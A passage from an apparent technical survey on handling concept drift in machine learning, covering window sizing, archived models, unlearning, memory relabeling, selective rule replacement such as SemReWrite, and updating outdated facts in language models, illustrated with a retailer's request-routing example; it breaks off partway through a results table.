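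However, a single contradiction is enough to count as a conflict, and it may come from a wrong label. If 10% of new labels are wrong and an old example has five new neighbors, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five is mislabeled. CM-DRIFT tries to remove such noise from the new window before it looks for conflicts. But this can also remove the first examples of a new rule, which disagree with their neighbors and can look like mistakes. Lu and colleagues' method therefore does not remove new examples as noise if they fall inside a drift region.

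### Inputs missing from the new window

The retailer's new data contain no recall requests, so every recall request in the pooled data comes from the earlier window, and localization on inputs flags recalls as strongly as possible. But the engineers have no new labels for recalls, so they cannot estimate P(Y | X, T) for them in the later window. They therefore cannot tell from these data whether the recall rule has changed.

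Deleting every old example in the drift region, including the recall examples, destroys a recall rule that may be correct. Deleting only the old examples that conflict with new ones will usually preserve the recall rule, but it would preserve an obsolete rule just as easily.

The conflict rule also protects recalls imperfectly, because an example's nearest neighbors may not be very similar to it. An old message about sending back a recalled heater could have an ordinary return from the new window among its neighbors. The two messages have different labels, so CM-DRIFT could delete the recall example, even though the current rules send them to different teams.

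To settle the matter, someone has to supply the current answer for an input that is not arriving. Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, reserve part of a limited labeling budget for this kind of check. Their method, PASS, spends some labels near past examples on which the model made large errors, and the rest on parts of the input space that nobody has checked recently. For these, it divides the space into cells, picks one at random and accepts it with probability

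min(1, steps since the last check / min(t, number of cells)),

where t is the number of steps so far. With 100 cells and at least 100 steps completed, it accepts a cell last checked 50 steps ago half the time, and one checked 5 steps ago only 5% of the time. Pyeon and colleagues developed PASS for models that predict numbers, and it detected local drift with fewer labels than competing methods in simulations and in a study of UK electricity prices.

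PASS assumes that someone can find the correct answer for any input it selects. In a factory this might take an expensive experiment, but the retailer's engineers can show the safety team a few old recall messages and ask where each should go today. Messages whose route hasn't changed can go into the stable set.

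## Forgetting by age, and keeping old models in reserve

Asking the safety team about old recall messages takes time, and many systems avoid such checks by using an example's age to decide whether it has expired. A *sliding window* keeps the newest n examples and drops the oldest when a new one arrives. Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, call this "time-based forgetting". It requires no drift alarm and no search for the affected region, but it deletes old recall examples along with old return examples.

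*Exponential decay* is a smoother version of the same idea. Whenever a new example arrives, the system multiplies the weight of every earlier one by a number λ slightly below 1. To track how often something happens, it needs to store only its latest estimate:

new estimate = λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × new observation,

where the observation is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over a long run, this estimate has the same random error as a window of (1 + λ) / (1 − λ) examples, and its evidence has the same average age. With λ = 0.97, the equivalent window is about 66 examples, although an example 66 steps old still has 13% of the newest one's weight.

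### How long should the window be?

Suppose the retailer wants to know what share of its returns come from abroad, and this share moves steadily by d with each return. An estimate from the latest n returns has two sources of error:

- **Chance.** If the true share is p, the standard deviation of the share in a random sample is √[p(1 − p) / n]. This is largest when p is one half, where it equals 1 / (2√n).
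- **Lag.** The average return in the window is about n/2 steps old, and the share has moved by about dn/2 since then.

Adding the two gives

error ≈ 1 / (2√n) + dn / 2.

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is smallest where its derivative with respect to n is zero:

−1 / (4n^(3/2)) + d / 2 = 0, so n = (1 / (2d))^(2/3).

If d is 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point per return, the best window is about 63 returns and the error is about 9.4 points. The best length depends on how you combine the two errors (minimizing the mean squared error gives 79), but it is still proportional to 1/d to the power of two-thirds. If the share drifts eight times more slowly, the best window is four times longer and the error is half as large.

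Now suppose that the share of returns that involve damaged goods does not move at all. Its estimate has no lag, so more data always helps:

| Returns in the window | Error for the moving share | Error for the steady share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.3 points | 15.8 points |
| 63 | 9.4 points | 6.3 points |
| 250 | 15.7 points | 3.2 points |

If the retailer has logged 10,000 returns, the engineers could use all of them to estimate the steady share to within about half a percentage point. Using a single window of 63 returns for both shares discards 9,937 good observations of the steady one and makes the error in that estimate more than twelve times as large. Separate windows would avoid this loss, but the engineers would first have to find out which quantities are changing.

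Forgetting by age is most harmful for rare types of request. A window of 63 requests of all types contains about three recalls on average, and has a 4% chance of containing none.

### Choosing a window when the rate of drift is unknown

The same trade-off applies to whole classifiers. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, describe it with three quantities. The classifier trains on the latest r examples, and Δ is the most that the distribution can change from one example to the next. The flexibility of the family of classifiers is its VC dimension, ν, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Leaving out constant factors,

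error from chance = √(ν / r)

error from drift = rΔ.

The best window has a length of order (ν / Δ²)^(1/3), which again varies with the rate of drift to the power of minus two-thirds. Its error is of order (νΔ)^(1/3). *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) gives the same formulas, with k in place of ν, for estimating the frequencies of k possible values.

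Engineers rarely know Δ, and they cannot measure it directly if they see only one example from each distribution. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm works without it:

1. Start with r = 1.
2. Compare the latest r examples with the latest 2r. Find the classifier in the family whose error rate differs most between the two sets.
3. If the difference is below a threshold, which shrinks as r grows, double r and return to step 2.
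4. If the difference is above the threshold, or too little data remains to double r, stop and train on the latest r examples.

With high probability, the algorithm's error is within a constant factor of the best error bound that any window could give. If nothing has drifted, the algorithm uses at least half of the data, and its error falls almost as fast as it would if the absence of drift were known in advance. Mazzetto and Upfal also prove that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

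Their analysis shows why a window's size should not be based on how fast the distribution changes. In one example, the labels in two small regions keep switching back and forth. The distribution changes by Δ at every step, but no past distribution is more than Δ from the present one, so even very old examples are nearly as good as new ones. A window based on the rate of change would discard most of the old examples, while the adaptive algorithm can keep them.

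Like ADWIN, the algorithm chooses one window for all types of request. Step 2 finds the largest difference, so a new returns policy can shorten the window for recalls too. Engineers could run the algorithm separately on each type of request if they had already sorted the requests. For many families of classifier, solving step 2 exactly also takes too much computation, although a less accurate approximation can be used instead.

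### Does age predict need?

One might delete an old answer because nobody is likely to need it again, even if it is still correct. Research on human memory gives this idea some support. In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, Anderson and Schooler (1991) examined the *New York Times*, parents' speech and electronic mail, and found that the probability of needing a particular memory depended on how recently, how often and in what pattern the item had come up before. People's ability to remember an item depends on the same factors in the same way. They argue that memory works this way because it is adapted to these regularities.

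A sliding window ignores how often and in what pattern a rule is used. Suppose it is November, and the retailer last used two rules in January. One was for a single promotion, and the other has sent returned gifts to the holiday desk every winter for ten years. The window treats both rules the same, although the second is about to become useful again.

Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, reserve the term "drift" for unforeseeable change. They treat a predictable cycle, such as hotter weather every summer, as part of the concept that a model should learn, so they would not count the gift rule's return as drift. They also criticize researchers for treating the storage of old examples as taboo and for assuming unrealistically scarce memory. A firm that can store its old data does not have to delete it just because it is old.

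Past use is a poor predictor of what people will need in an emergency. If nobody has used a company's fire procedure or its instructions for a discontinued product in ten years, a system that predicts need from past use would rank the two equally. Someone has to specify in the system that losing the fire procedure could lead to deaths.

Past use also does not show whether an answer is still correct. On the day the returns policy changed, the store-team rule was probably the one the retailer had used most often and most recently. A method that keeps rules based on predicted need would correctly predict more returns, but it would keep the outdated rule for handling them.

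### Bringing old models back

Instead of predicting which knowledge it will need, a system can archive its old models and test them when the data change. Widmer and Kubat's FLORA3 does this for simple descriptions such as "small and red", which it learns from labeled examples. It builds on FLORA2, which only adjusts the length of a window. FLORA2 cuts the window by 20% when it suspects drift, for example because its accuracy is below 70% and falling. FLORA3 adds an archive:

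1. When the current description seems stable, store a copy unless the archive already has one.
2. When drift seems likely, find the archived descriptions that agree with the newest example. Choose the one that best fits the labeled examples in the window.
3. Refit that description to the window, and remove any part that matches no example there.
4. Adopt the result if it is simpler than the current description.

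The third step allows for a concept that returns in a slightly different form. Widmer and Kubat mention fashion as a prime example.

The test of FLORA3 used blocks that varied in size, color and shape. The concept was "small and red" for 40 examples, "green or circular" for the next 40 and "medium or large" for 40 more, and the cycle ran three times. Once the concepts began to repeat, FLORA3 recovered from nearly every change faster than FLORA2. But it did worse than FLORA2 when "medium or large" first appeared, because it sometimes brought back an old description by mistake. It usually stored between four and seven descriptions, although there were only three concepts.

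Noise and slow drift made FLORA3 less reliable. It required descriptions to agree with every example in the window, so a single wrong label could disqualify a good description. The next version, FLORA4, keeps a description as long as its accuracy is significantly higher than the frequency of the class it predicts.

### Letting old classifiers vote

Learn++.NSE never has to decide that an old concept has returned. Elwell and Polikar (2011), in *Incremental Learning of Concept Drift in Nonstationary Environments*, designed it to train a new classifier on every batch of labeled data, keep all the earlier ones and let them vote. It tests every classifier on each new batch and gives it a voting weight. In simplified form, if a classifier's error rate is e, then

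weight = ln[(1 − e) / e].

A classifier with an error rate of 10% gets a weight of 2.2, and one with an error rate of 40% gets 0.4. At 50% or more the weight is zero, but the classifier stays in the archive and can regain a positive weight. The full algorithm also averages each classifier's results over several batches, emphasizing recent ones, and penalizes mistakes more heavily on examples that the existing group got wrong.

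In one experiment, classifiers predicted the color at each point on a rotating checkerboard from 25 new examples per step. The pattern repeated after half a turn, which took 200 steps when the board rotated at a constant speed. Classifiers regained high weights 200 steps after their creation, when their knowledge became useful again. Their weights were low after 100 and 300 steps, when the colors were reversed.

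Elwell and Polikar also predicted rain at an air force base in Nebraska, using 50 years of daily weather records. The classifiers learned from 30 days at a time and predicted the next 30. With support vector machines as the individual classifiers, the results were as follows:

| Method | Classifiers kept | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learn++.NSE | all, up to 583 | 78.8% |
| SEA, an earlier voting method | at most 25 | 77.8% |
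| Newest classifier alone | 1 | 67.8% |

About 69% of the days were dry, so a forecast of no rain every day would have been slightly more accurate than the newest classifier. Old knowledge was clearly valuable, but keeping hundreds of classifiers instead of 25 added only one percentage point of accuracy, and the difference was statistically significant only at certain times. On the same data, Learn++.NSE took 117 seconds to run and SEA took 12. The gap widens as a stream continues, because Learn++.NSE tests its whole archive on every new batch.

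Limiting the size of the archive requires a rule for deleting classifiers. Elwell and Polikar (2009), in *Incremental Learning in Nonstationary Environments with Controlled Forgetting*, limited Learn++.NSE to 25 classifiers and compared two rules. When concepts recurred, deleting the oldest classifier often gave worse results than using a single new classifier with no archive. Deleting the classifier with the highest current error worked better, and after abrupt changes that did not repeat, the limited ensemble recovered at least as fast as the full archive. On the checkerboard, however, keeping every classifier worked best. An error-based rule can delete the December classifier in January, when it does badly, even though it will be needed again.

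### What an archive can miss

FLORA3 and Learn++.NSE need labeled examples to recognize a returning concept. If labels arrive a week late, the retailer will misroute the first week of returned gifts even though the correct model is in its archive. The retailer could switch to that model on time by using a calendar.

A large archive also increases the risk of a mistaken match. Suppose the retailer has 100 old classifiers that are no better than coin flips on a new yes-or-no question, and tests each on 25 labeled examples. Each has a 2% chance of getting at least 18 right, but if their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them will do so is 89%. Averaging over several batches, as Learn++.NSE does, reduces this risk but delays the response to a concept that really has returned.

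Voting has a further weakness when only some answers have changed. In weeks without recalls, the retailer's old model routes about 67% of requests correctly after the policy change, while a retrained one routes 95% correctly. By the simplified formula, the old model gets a weight of about 0.7 and the new one 2.9, so one new model outvotes four old ones. This is sensible for returns, but the same weights apply when a recall arrives. The old models have learned the recall rule and the new one often gets it wrong, yet it still outvotes them. Elwell and Polikar mention an alternative by Tsymbal, which gives a classifier more weight on inputs similar to its training data. That would help the old models on recalls if the similarity measure distinguishes recalls from ordinary returns.

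Part of an archived model may also become outdated while the model is out of use. If the retailer closes its holiday desk in June, last December's model will still send returned gifts there. It may score well on the first December batch anyway because its other routes are correct.

### Unlearning instead of retraining

Retraining a large network from scratch each time its training window moves takes a lot of computation. *Unlearning-based sliding window for continual learning under concept drift* (Woźniak, Klonowski and colleagues, March 2026) proposes using machine unlearning to remove the oldest data with less computation. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves approximately as if certain examples had never been in its training data. Researchers developed it mainly for other purposes, such as honoring requests to delete personal data.

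Their method, UIL, divides the stream into equal chunks and uses a window of L chunks. It trains normally until the window is full. Then, for each new chunk:

1. Calculate the gradient of the model's loss on the oldest chunk, which shows how that chunk pulls on the parameters.
2. Adjust the gradient for the curvature of the loss, using an approximation based on a small sample of the data.
3. Change the parameters to cancel the oldest chunk's estimated influence.
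4. Train the model briefly on the new chunk.

An ordinary sliding window would instead reset the model and train it on all L chunks, so each update takes more computation as L grows. The computation for a UIL update depends on the chunk size and does not grow with L.

The savings come with an approximation error. Suppose each update moves the parameters at most δ further from those that full retraining would produce. After a sudden drift, it takes L updates to replace the whole window, and the parameters can then be off by Lδ. Woźniak and colleagues show that the extra loss is at most

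(β / 2) × (Lδ)²,

where β limits how sharply the loss can curve. Doubling the window therefore quadruples the bound, and they recommend occasional full retraining when the window is long. On data that do not drift, their analysis finds that the error settles at a fixed level if training corrects it strongly enough. The analysis assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point and curves upward in every direction. Deep neural networks generally don't satisfy this assumption, so the guarantee doesn't cover the network in their experiments, ResNet18.

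They tested four abrupt changes. Two added noise to images of handwritten digits or removed it. The other two used Fashion-MNIST and changed which types of clothing counted as fashionable. Recovery time is the number of chunks the model took to regain its accuracy:

| Change | Seconds per batch, full retraining | Seconds per batch, UIL | Recovery time, full retraining | Recovery time, UIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
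| Clean digits to noisy | 6.67 | 2.19 | 17.00 | 6.33 |
| Noisy digits to clean | 6.67 | 2.18 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Clothing categories, first direction | 6.27 | 2.04 | 10.33 | 13.00 |
| Clothing categories, reverse direction | 6.27 | 2.04 | 13.33 | 47.00 |

UIL was about three times faster in every test, but it recovered faster only on the digits. Noise doesn't change which digit an image shows, so the drift there was virtual and the old labels were still correct. The clothing tests changed the correct answers, making the old ones obsolete, and UIL recovered more slowly, in one case taking more than three times as long. Woźniak and colleagues suggest that approximate unlearning has more difficulty when the meaning of the classes changes, but four tests on two sets of small images are too few to establish a general rule.

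UIL also removes every chunk at the same age, whether or not anything in it has expired. Woźniak and colleagues leave for future work a drift detector that would control the rate of unlearning, so that the system could pause when the data stop changing. A detector that reports only when a change occurred would still not distinguish old returns from old recalls. Unlearning methods can in principle remove any chosen set of examples, so once the engineers had identified the returns that carry the old route, they could remove only those.

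## Replacing outdated rules in classifiers

Deleting outdated examples from the training data does not by itself correct a network that has already learned from them. Engineers also need to train the network on the new rule, and they usually add some protection against catastrophic forgetting when they do. After real drift, that protection can preserve the old rule.

### How protection preserves errors

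Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = (λ / 2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of a parameter, θᵢ* is its value after earlier training, Fᵢ estimates how much the earlier answers depended on that parameter, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula does not account for whether those answers are still correct, so the penalty also makes it harder to change the parameters that the old returns route depended on.

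*Distillation* trains a new model to match the outputs of an earlier one. If the earlier model assigns a return to the store team with 95% probability, matching that output trains the new model to favor the store team too.

Replay has the same problem when a stored label has become wrong. *LibContinual* (2025), a software library for continual learning, describes the usual training objective as

total loss = loss on new data + β × loss on stored examples,

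where β sets how much the stored examples count. Suppose that β is 1 and that the retailer's system replays one old return, labeled "store team", at every update. A new return with the same wording and the correct label, "warehouse team", arrives in one update out of four. If the model gives the warehouse team a probability of p and the store team the rest, its average loss on this wording is

−¼ ln p − ln(1 − p).

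The average loss is lowest when p, the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, is ¼ / (¼ + 1) = 20%, so training pushes the model toward 80% confidence in the obsolete answer. Over 1,000 updates, the system trains on one wrong label 1,000 times and on 250 correct labels once each. Even if a correctly labeled return arrived in every update, p would rise only to 50%.

Most systems replay a random selection from memory, so a single example appears less often than this, but a memory full of old returns has a similar effect. Lowering β would reduce the influence of the stale labels, but it would also weaken the protection for recalls.

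### Relabeling the memory

*Class-Incremental Experience Replay for Continual Learning under Concept Drift* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2021) considers a recommendation system whose user stops liking a topic. The stored "like" examples are now wrong. Some systems sort stored examples into clusters of similar items, each with one label, but this does not solve the problem because new "dislike" examples join a "dislike" cluster and the system keeps replaying the old "like" cluster.

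Their method, the reactive subspace buffer, gives each cluster a record of the latest 100 examples that arrived near its center, whatever their labels. If enough of them disagree with the cluster's label, the system switches the whole cluster to the new label and updates it from the record. It can also split a cluster whose labels are mixed. In the meantime, it replays an example from the cluster with probability

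tanh[4 × (c₁ − c₂) / (c₁ + c₂)],

where c₁ and c₂ are the counts of the two most common labels in the record. If the labels are split 90 to 10, this probability is over 99%. At 52 to 48 it is only 16%, so the system mostly stops replaying examples whose labels are in doubt.

This method would suit the retailer's policy change. New returns would change the label on the cluster of old returns to the warehouse team, and the recall cluster would keep its label during periods with no recalls. However, the method needs a label for every incoming example. It also removes very small clusters, which could include a rare type of request.

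### Adaptive Memory Realignment

Relabeling assumes that old examples still resemble current ones. Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, object that the appearance of a class can change too, in which case relabeled old examples may only waste space. Their method, Adaptive Memory Realignment (AMR), replaces them:

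1. When a known class appears in new data, gather the incoming examples of that class and the stored ones.
2. Run both groups through a fixed, pretrained image network. For each image, calculate the entropy of the network's prediction, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the probability it gives to class k. Entropy is high when the network is unsure.
3. Compare the two groups' entropies with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. A significant difference at the 5% level counts as drift.
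4. If the class has drifted, delete all its stored examples.
5. Fill the empty places with new labeled examples of the class.
6. Train the model on the new data and the refilled memory together.

Ordinary replay systems also replace stored examples over time, but they choose which ones to replace at random. Ashrafee and colleagues estimate that if a memory holds equal numbers of examples from K classes, n new examples of a drifted class will replace only about n/K of that class's stale examples. With ten classes and 500 stored examples of each, 500 new examples would replace about 50 stale ones.

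They tested AMR on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet. A network learned a few classes at a time, and at set points the earlier classes came back with their images scrambled. The comparison method, full relearning, retrained the network on a full set of labeled images from the new distribution. These are the final average accuracies on CIFAR-10 with the simplest form of replay:

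| Stored examples | Drifts | No adaptation | AMR | Full relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 32.4% | 51.9% | 56.0% |
| 500 | 2 | 29.3% | 49.3% | 46.9% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 47.6% | 73.9% | 75.3% |
| 5,000 | 2 | 36.1% | 65.3% | 63.2% |

Without drift, replay scored 34.4% with the small memory of 500 examples and 66.2% with the large memory of 5,000. Two drifts lowered these scores by about 5 and 30 points, respectively. Ashrafee and colleagues suggest that a large memory keeps reinforcing outdated features. On Fashion-MNIST, one replay method scored lower with the large memory than with the small one after two drifts, at 58.5% against 63.1%.

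AMR also needs far fewer labels than full relearning, especially with a small memory. On CIFAR-10, Ashrafee and colleagues used 125 new labels per drifted class with the small memory and 1,250 with the large one, compared with 5,000 for full relearning. On CIFAR-100, they used 10 and 100, compared with 500.

A very small memory can make AMR counterproductive. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a memory of 500 examples holds only two or three per class. After two drifts, one replay method scored 10.7% there without adaptation and 7.3% with AMR. Ashrafee and colleagues recommend a memory of 5,000 examples for large datasets like this one.

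The comparison with no adaptation probably exaggerates the benefit of deleting stale examples, because the unadapted network received no new labels for the drifted classes. A fairer control would train the network on the same new examples without deleting the old ones.

Scrambling a picture of a truck doesn't change its correct label, so the drift in these tests was virtual and the deleted examples were still correctly labeled. The network might need those examples if ordinary pictures of trucks came back. Ashrafee and colleagues acknowledge that replacing a whole class can discard parts of it that are still relevant.

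AMR could fail in a different way after the retailer's policy change, because it checks each label separately. The new returns have the label "warehouse team", so AMR would compare them with older warehouse requests. It might find a difference and delete those older requests, even though their labels are correct. The stale returns are stored under "store team", and if that team no longer receives requests, AMR never checks them and they stay in memory.

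### SemReWrite

Lamaakal and colleagues proved that unlabeled inputs cannot show whether a rule has changed, and they designed their method, SemReWrite, for changes that someone announces. The method updates an image classifier using the old and new definitions of its concepts, a pool of unlabeled images, and a few images labeled under the new definitions (four per changed concept by default).

The main version uses CLIP, a pretrained model that represents images and text as comparable lists of numbers, called vectors. SemReWrite leaves CLIP's own parameters alone and works as follows:

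1. Convert the old and new definitions into vectors.
2. For each image x, calculate the probability of each concept under the old definitions and again under the new ones. Let d(x) be the difference between the two results, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Train a small network on the relabeled images to produce a second estimate, g(x), of how likely the change is to affect the image.
4. Average the two: a(x) = ½ d(x) + ½ g(x).
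5. Replace the image's vector h with h + a(x) × UVᵀh, rescaled to length 1. U and V are small matrices that training adjusts.

An image with a(x) near 0 keeps almost the same vector as before, while one with a(x) near 1 receives nearly the full change.

Training rewards the new labels and penalizes any probability that remains on an old answer that conflicts with them. To protect everything else, it uses a restricted form of distillation:

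preservation loss = Σ (1 − a(x)) × KL[old(x) ‖ new(x)] / Σ (1 − a(x)).

Both sums run over the unlabeled images. old(x) and new(x) are each model's probabilities for the concepts whose definitions have not changed, rescaled to add up to 1. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two. The factor 1 − a(x) gives the most weight to images that the change probably does not affect.

Suppose the old model gives a photograph a 60% chance of showing a vehicle, 30% a bridge and 10% a building, and the new definitions split "vehicle" into "car" and "truck". Ordinary distillation would train the new model to match all three numbers. The restricted version leaves out the 60% and trains the new model to keep a bridge three times as likely as a building.

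This restriction leaves a gap that would matter if the retailer applied the same loss to its requests. Suppose the old model gives a recall message a 90% chance of belonging to the safety team, 5% to the delivery team and 5% to the store team. After the update, it gives 9% to the safety team, 0.5% to the delivery team and 90.5% to the warehouse team. The loss compares only safety with delivery, because the definitions of the store and warehouse teams have changed. Their ratio is still 18 to 1, so the loss is zero even though the model now sends the recall message to the wrong team. The recall rule is safe only if a(x) is low for recall messages or another part of training prevents the error.

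### Measuring selective replacement

Lamaakal and colleagues score an updated model with four measures:

- **Rewrite accuracy (RA)** is the share of affected inputs that the model classifies correctly under the new rules.
- **Preservation accuracy (PA)** is the share of unaffected inputs that it classifies correctly.
- **Obsolete retention (OR)** shows how far the model still favors old answers that are no longer valid. Lamaakal and colleagues describe it both as leftover probability and as leftover predictions, and do not give a formula.
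- **The selective revision score (SRS)** combines the first two as 2 × RA × PA / (RA + PA). This is their harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low.

Unlike average accuracy, these measures separate intentional replacement from harmful forgetting. But preservation accuracy is itself an average, so it can hide damage to a rare type of input. After the retailer's retraining, rewrite accuracy on returns is 95%. Preservation accuracy across deliveries and recalls is (0.35 × 95% + 0.05 × 40%) / 0.40 ≈ 88%. The selective revision score is therefore about 91%, even though the model misroutes 60% of recalls.

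### Results

The benchmark for SemReWrite, EvoShift-Bench, changes the labeling rules for existing image collections. In one collection of bird photographs, for example, Class A first includes birds with a red wing, and the revised rule adds birds with a striped breast. Other changes split a class, merge classes or restore an earlier definition. These changes are therefore real drift, unlike the scrambling in the tests of AMR.

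These are the main results, with four relabeled images for each changed concept:

| Method | Rewrite accuracy | Preservation accuracy | Obsolete retention | Selective revision score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, unchanged | 51.6% | 94.2% | 41.8% | 66.7% |
| New definitions, no training | 65.8% | 92.5% | 29.7% | 76.9% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 84.7% | 80.1% | 13.6% | 82.3% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 73.8% | 92.4% | 27.1% | 82.1% |
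| Learning without Forgetting | 76.2% | 92.1% | 24.6% | 83.4% |
| Replay | 78.4% | 91.0% | 21.9% | 84.2% |
| SemReWrite | 88.9% | 93.4% | 7.9% | 91.1% |

Fine-tuned classifiers learned most of the new rules, but their knowledge of the unaffected ones got worse. The three standard defenses against forgetting protected the unaffected rules but also preserved more of the obsolete ones. The result probably understates this problem for replay, because Lamaakal and colleagues filled the replay memory only with examples from stable concepts. A memory that also contained outdated labels would reinforce the old rules more strongly.

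With fine-tuning, increasing the number of relabeled images per changed concept from one to 16 raised rewrite accuracy from 74.2% to 90.1% but lowered preservation accuracy from 84.8% to 74.2%. With SemReWrite, the same increase raised rewrite accuracy from 79.2% to 92.6%, and preservation accuracy stayed above 92%.

SemReWrite also lost little accuracy when an earlier definition returned after an intervening change. It scored 89.0% when the definition first applied and 87.8% when it returned, while fine-tuning fell from 87.9% to 75.5%.

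Removing parts of SemReWrite shows what each contributes:

| Version | Rewrite accuracy | Preservation accuracy | Obsolete retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 88.9% | 93.4% | 7.9% |
| No estimate of which images are affected | 87.7% | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| No preservation loss | 90.2% | 79.0% | 7.3% |
| No penalty on old answers | 84.5% | 93.2% | 18.9% |

The model can learn the new rules without estimating which images are affected, but it then damages many of the unaffected ones. Lamaakal and colleagues analyze a simplified version that either applies the full change to an input or leaves it alone. They prove that mistakes in this choice add at most

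(share affected × miss rate) + (share unaffected × false-alarm rate)

to its error rate. If a change affects 5% of inputs and both rates are 10%, this comes to 0.5% + 9.5% = 10%. False alarms account for almost all of it, so they matter most when a change is narrow.

Some of the reported numbers are hard to reconcile. Every affected image has a different correct label under the new rules, so a model that follows the old rules should get nearly all of them wrong. Yet the unchanged model scored 51.6% on them, and Lamaakal and colleagues do not explain why. In another test, after five successive changes, they report an overall accuracy of 86.5%, which is lower than both the 86.9% on affected images and the 92.4% on unaffected ones. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the other two, as they prove, so it should lie between them. The comparisons between methods are plausible given how the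 methods work, but the exact figures need independent checking.

### What people have to supply

The methods differ in how much information they need about the change:

| Method | Does someone have to announce the change? | Labels needed | Other information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight penalties, replay and distillation | No | labels for the new training data | none |
| Reactive subspace buffer | No | one for every incoming example | none |
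| AMR | No | labels for incoming examples, including enough to refill each drifted class's share of the memory | a pretrained network for detecting drift |
| SemReWrite | Yes | by default, four for each changed concept | old and new definitions, including which concepts are unchanged |

SemReWrite needs few labels because people supply the definitions. This could help with recalls, which are missing from the retailer's new data. The reactive subspace buffer and AMR update a rule only when examples of it arrive, so they would keep the recall rule unchanged whether or not it was still correct. With SemReWrite, the safety team could confirm in writing that the rule had not changed.

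The method then depends on how well people write the definitions. When Lamaakal and colleagues deliberately left important details out, rewrite accuracy fell from 88.9% to 77.6% and preservation accuracy from 93.4% to 88.0%. Rewording a complete definition made little difference. They also list situations where a clear definition is not enough:

- The new rule depends on something the image does not show, such as whether a vehicle has a commercial registration.
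- The new boundary is too subtle for a few labeled examples to locate.
- The new definition contradicts relationships between concepts that the system has stored.
- The change affects nearly everything, so there is little left to preserve and ordinary retraining may work as well.

### From simulated drift to deployment

Researchers simulate drift so that they know exactly what changed, but real changes can be much harder to detect and may do less damage. Ashrafee and colleagues also tested AMR on CLEAR-10, a set of photographs taken between 2004 and 2014. They trained a network on classes from the early years, then reintroduced those classes with photographs taken eight to ten years later. AMR's original detector detected only about half of the changes. Another detector, which compares image features instead of the network's uncertainty, detected nearly all of them.

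The drift also did little harm. The simplest form of replay scored 45.0% without drift and 44.3% with it. AMR raised the score under drift to 51.5%, and full relearning raised it to 47.5%. Since drift had lowered the score by less than one point, most of AMR's seven-point gain cannot be recovery from drift and more likely came from the new labeled examples. With a different replay method, full relearning scored higher than AMR (59.3% versus 53.0%).

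EvoShift-Bench tests real drift, but under favorable conditions. The researchers wrote the new rules and used them to produce the definitions, the relabeled images and the correct answers for the test. In a firm, a policy memo might omit an exception that staff apply in practice, and the first new labels might contain mistakes. Lamaakal and colleagues tested label errors separately and found that SemReWrite's selective revision score fell from 91.1% to 85.9% when 30% of the new labels were wrong. But they chose those errors at random, so the test does not cover consistent mistakes, such as staff all misreading the new returns policy in the same way.

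## Updating changed facts in language models

SemReWrite needs old and new definitions of every concept that changes. This is manageable for a few routing categories, but a language model has learned millions of facts from text, and nobody has a list of them. Engineers can update the model by continuing its training on recent text, editing individual facts in its parameters, or giving it written notes to consult without changing the parameters.

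### Early tests of continued training

Jang and colleagues measured how much knowledge a language model gains and loses through continued training. They took T5, a 737-million-parameter model trained on text from 2019 and 2020, and trained it further on about 222,000 recent news articles. Before and after this training, they had it complete sentences such as "Dante was born in". Separate tests covered facts that do not change over time, facts that had changed, and new facts.

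They compared training methods with the following ratio, in which every term is a number of percentage points:

ratio = loss on time-invariant facts / (gain on changed facts + gain on new facts).

Ordinary training cut the score on time-invariant facts from 24.17% to 12.89%. The score on changed facts rose from 1.62% to 10.17%, and the score on new facts rose from about 1.88% to 3.77%. (The 1.88% follows from the other reported results.) The ratio is therefore

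(24.17 − 12.89) / [(10.17 − 1.62) + (3.77 − 1.88)] = 11.28 / 10.44 ≈ 1.08.

Jang and colleagues interpret a ratio of 1 as one fact forgotten for each fact gained. But their test of time-invariant facts has 17,474 questions, and the other two have 924 and 797. If every question counts equally, ordinary training lost about 1,970 facts from the tests and gained about 94. The ratio is still useful for comparing methods on the same tests:

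| Training method | Time-invariant facts | Changed facts | New facts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 12.89% | 10.17% | 3.77% | 1.08 |
| Replay of the original text | 13.92% | 6.49% | 2.89% | 1.74 |
| LoRA (small added matrices) | 16.58% | 12.77% | 4.52% | 0.55 |
| A second, smaller encoder | 20.29% | 12.66% | 4.65% | 0.28 |

Replay had the worst ratio, probably because the original text still contained the outdated answers. The best methods froze some or all of the original parameters and trained added ones, but the method with a second encoder added 36 million parameters with every round of updates. Repetition also increased forgetting. Ordinary training on a tenth of the articles, with eight passes instead of four, left the time-invariant score at 11.86%, even though it took only a fifth as many steps.

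These tests could not show whether a new answer had replaced the old one. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Carpe Diem*, therefore built EvolvingQA, a benchmark that scores both the old and new answers to the same question. They compared monthly Wikipedia snapshots from February to August 2023 and had GPT-3.5 write questions about the differences. For example, the article on Alaska said in February that it would be the 16th largest country if it were independent, and in March that it would be the 17th.

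After six monthly updates, the scores for word overlap with each answer, out of 100, were as follows:

| Method | Unchanged facts | Outdated answers | Updated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 10.37 | 7.58 | 7.28 |
| Training all parameters | 7.66 | 7.03 | 7.59 |
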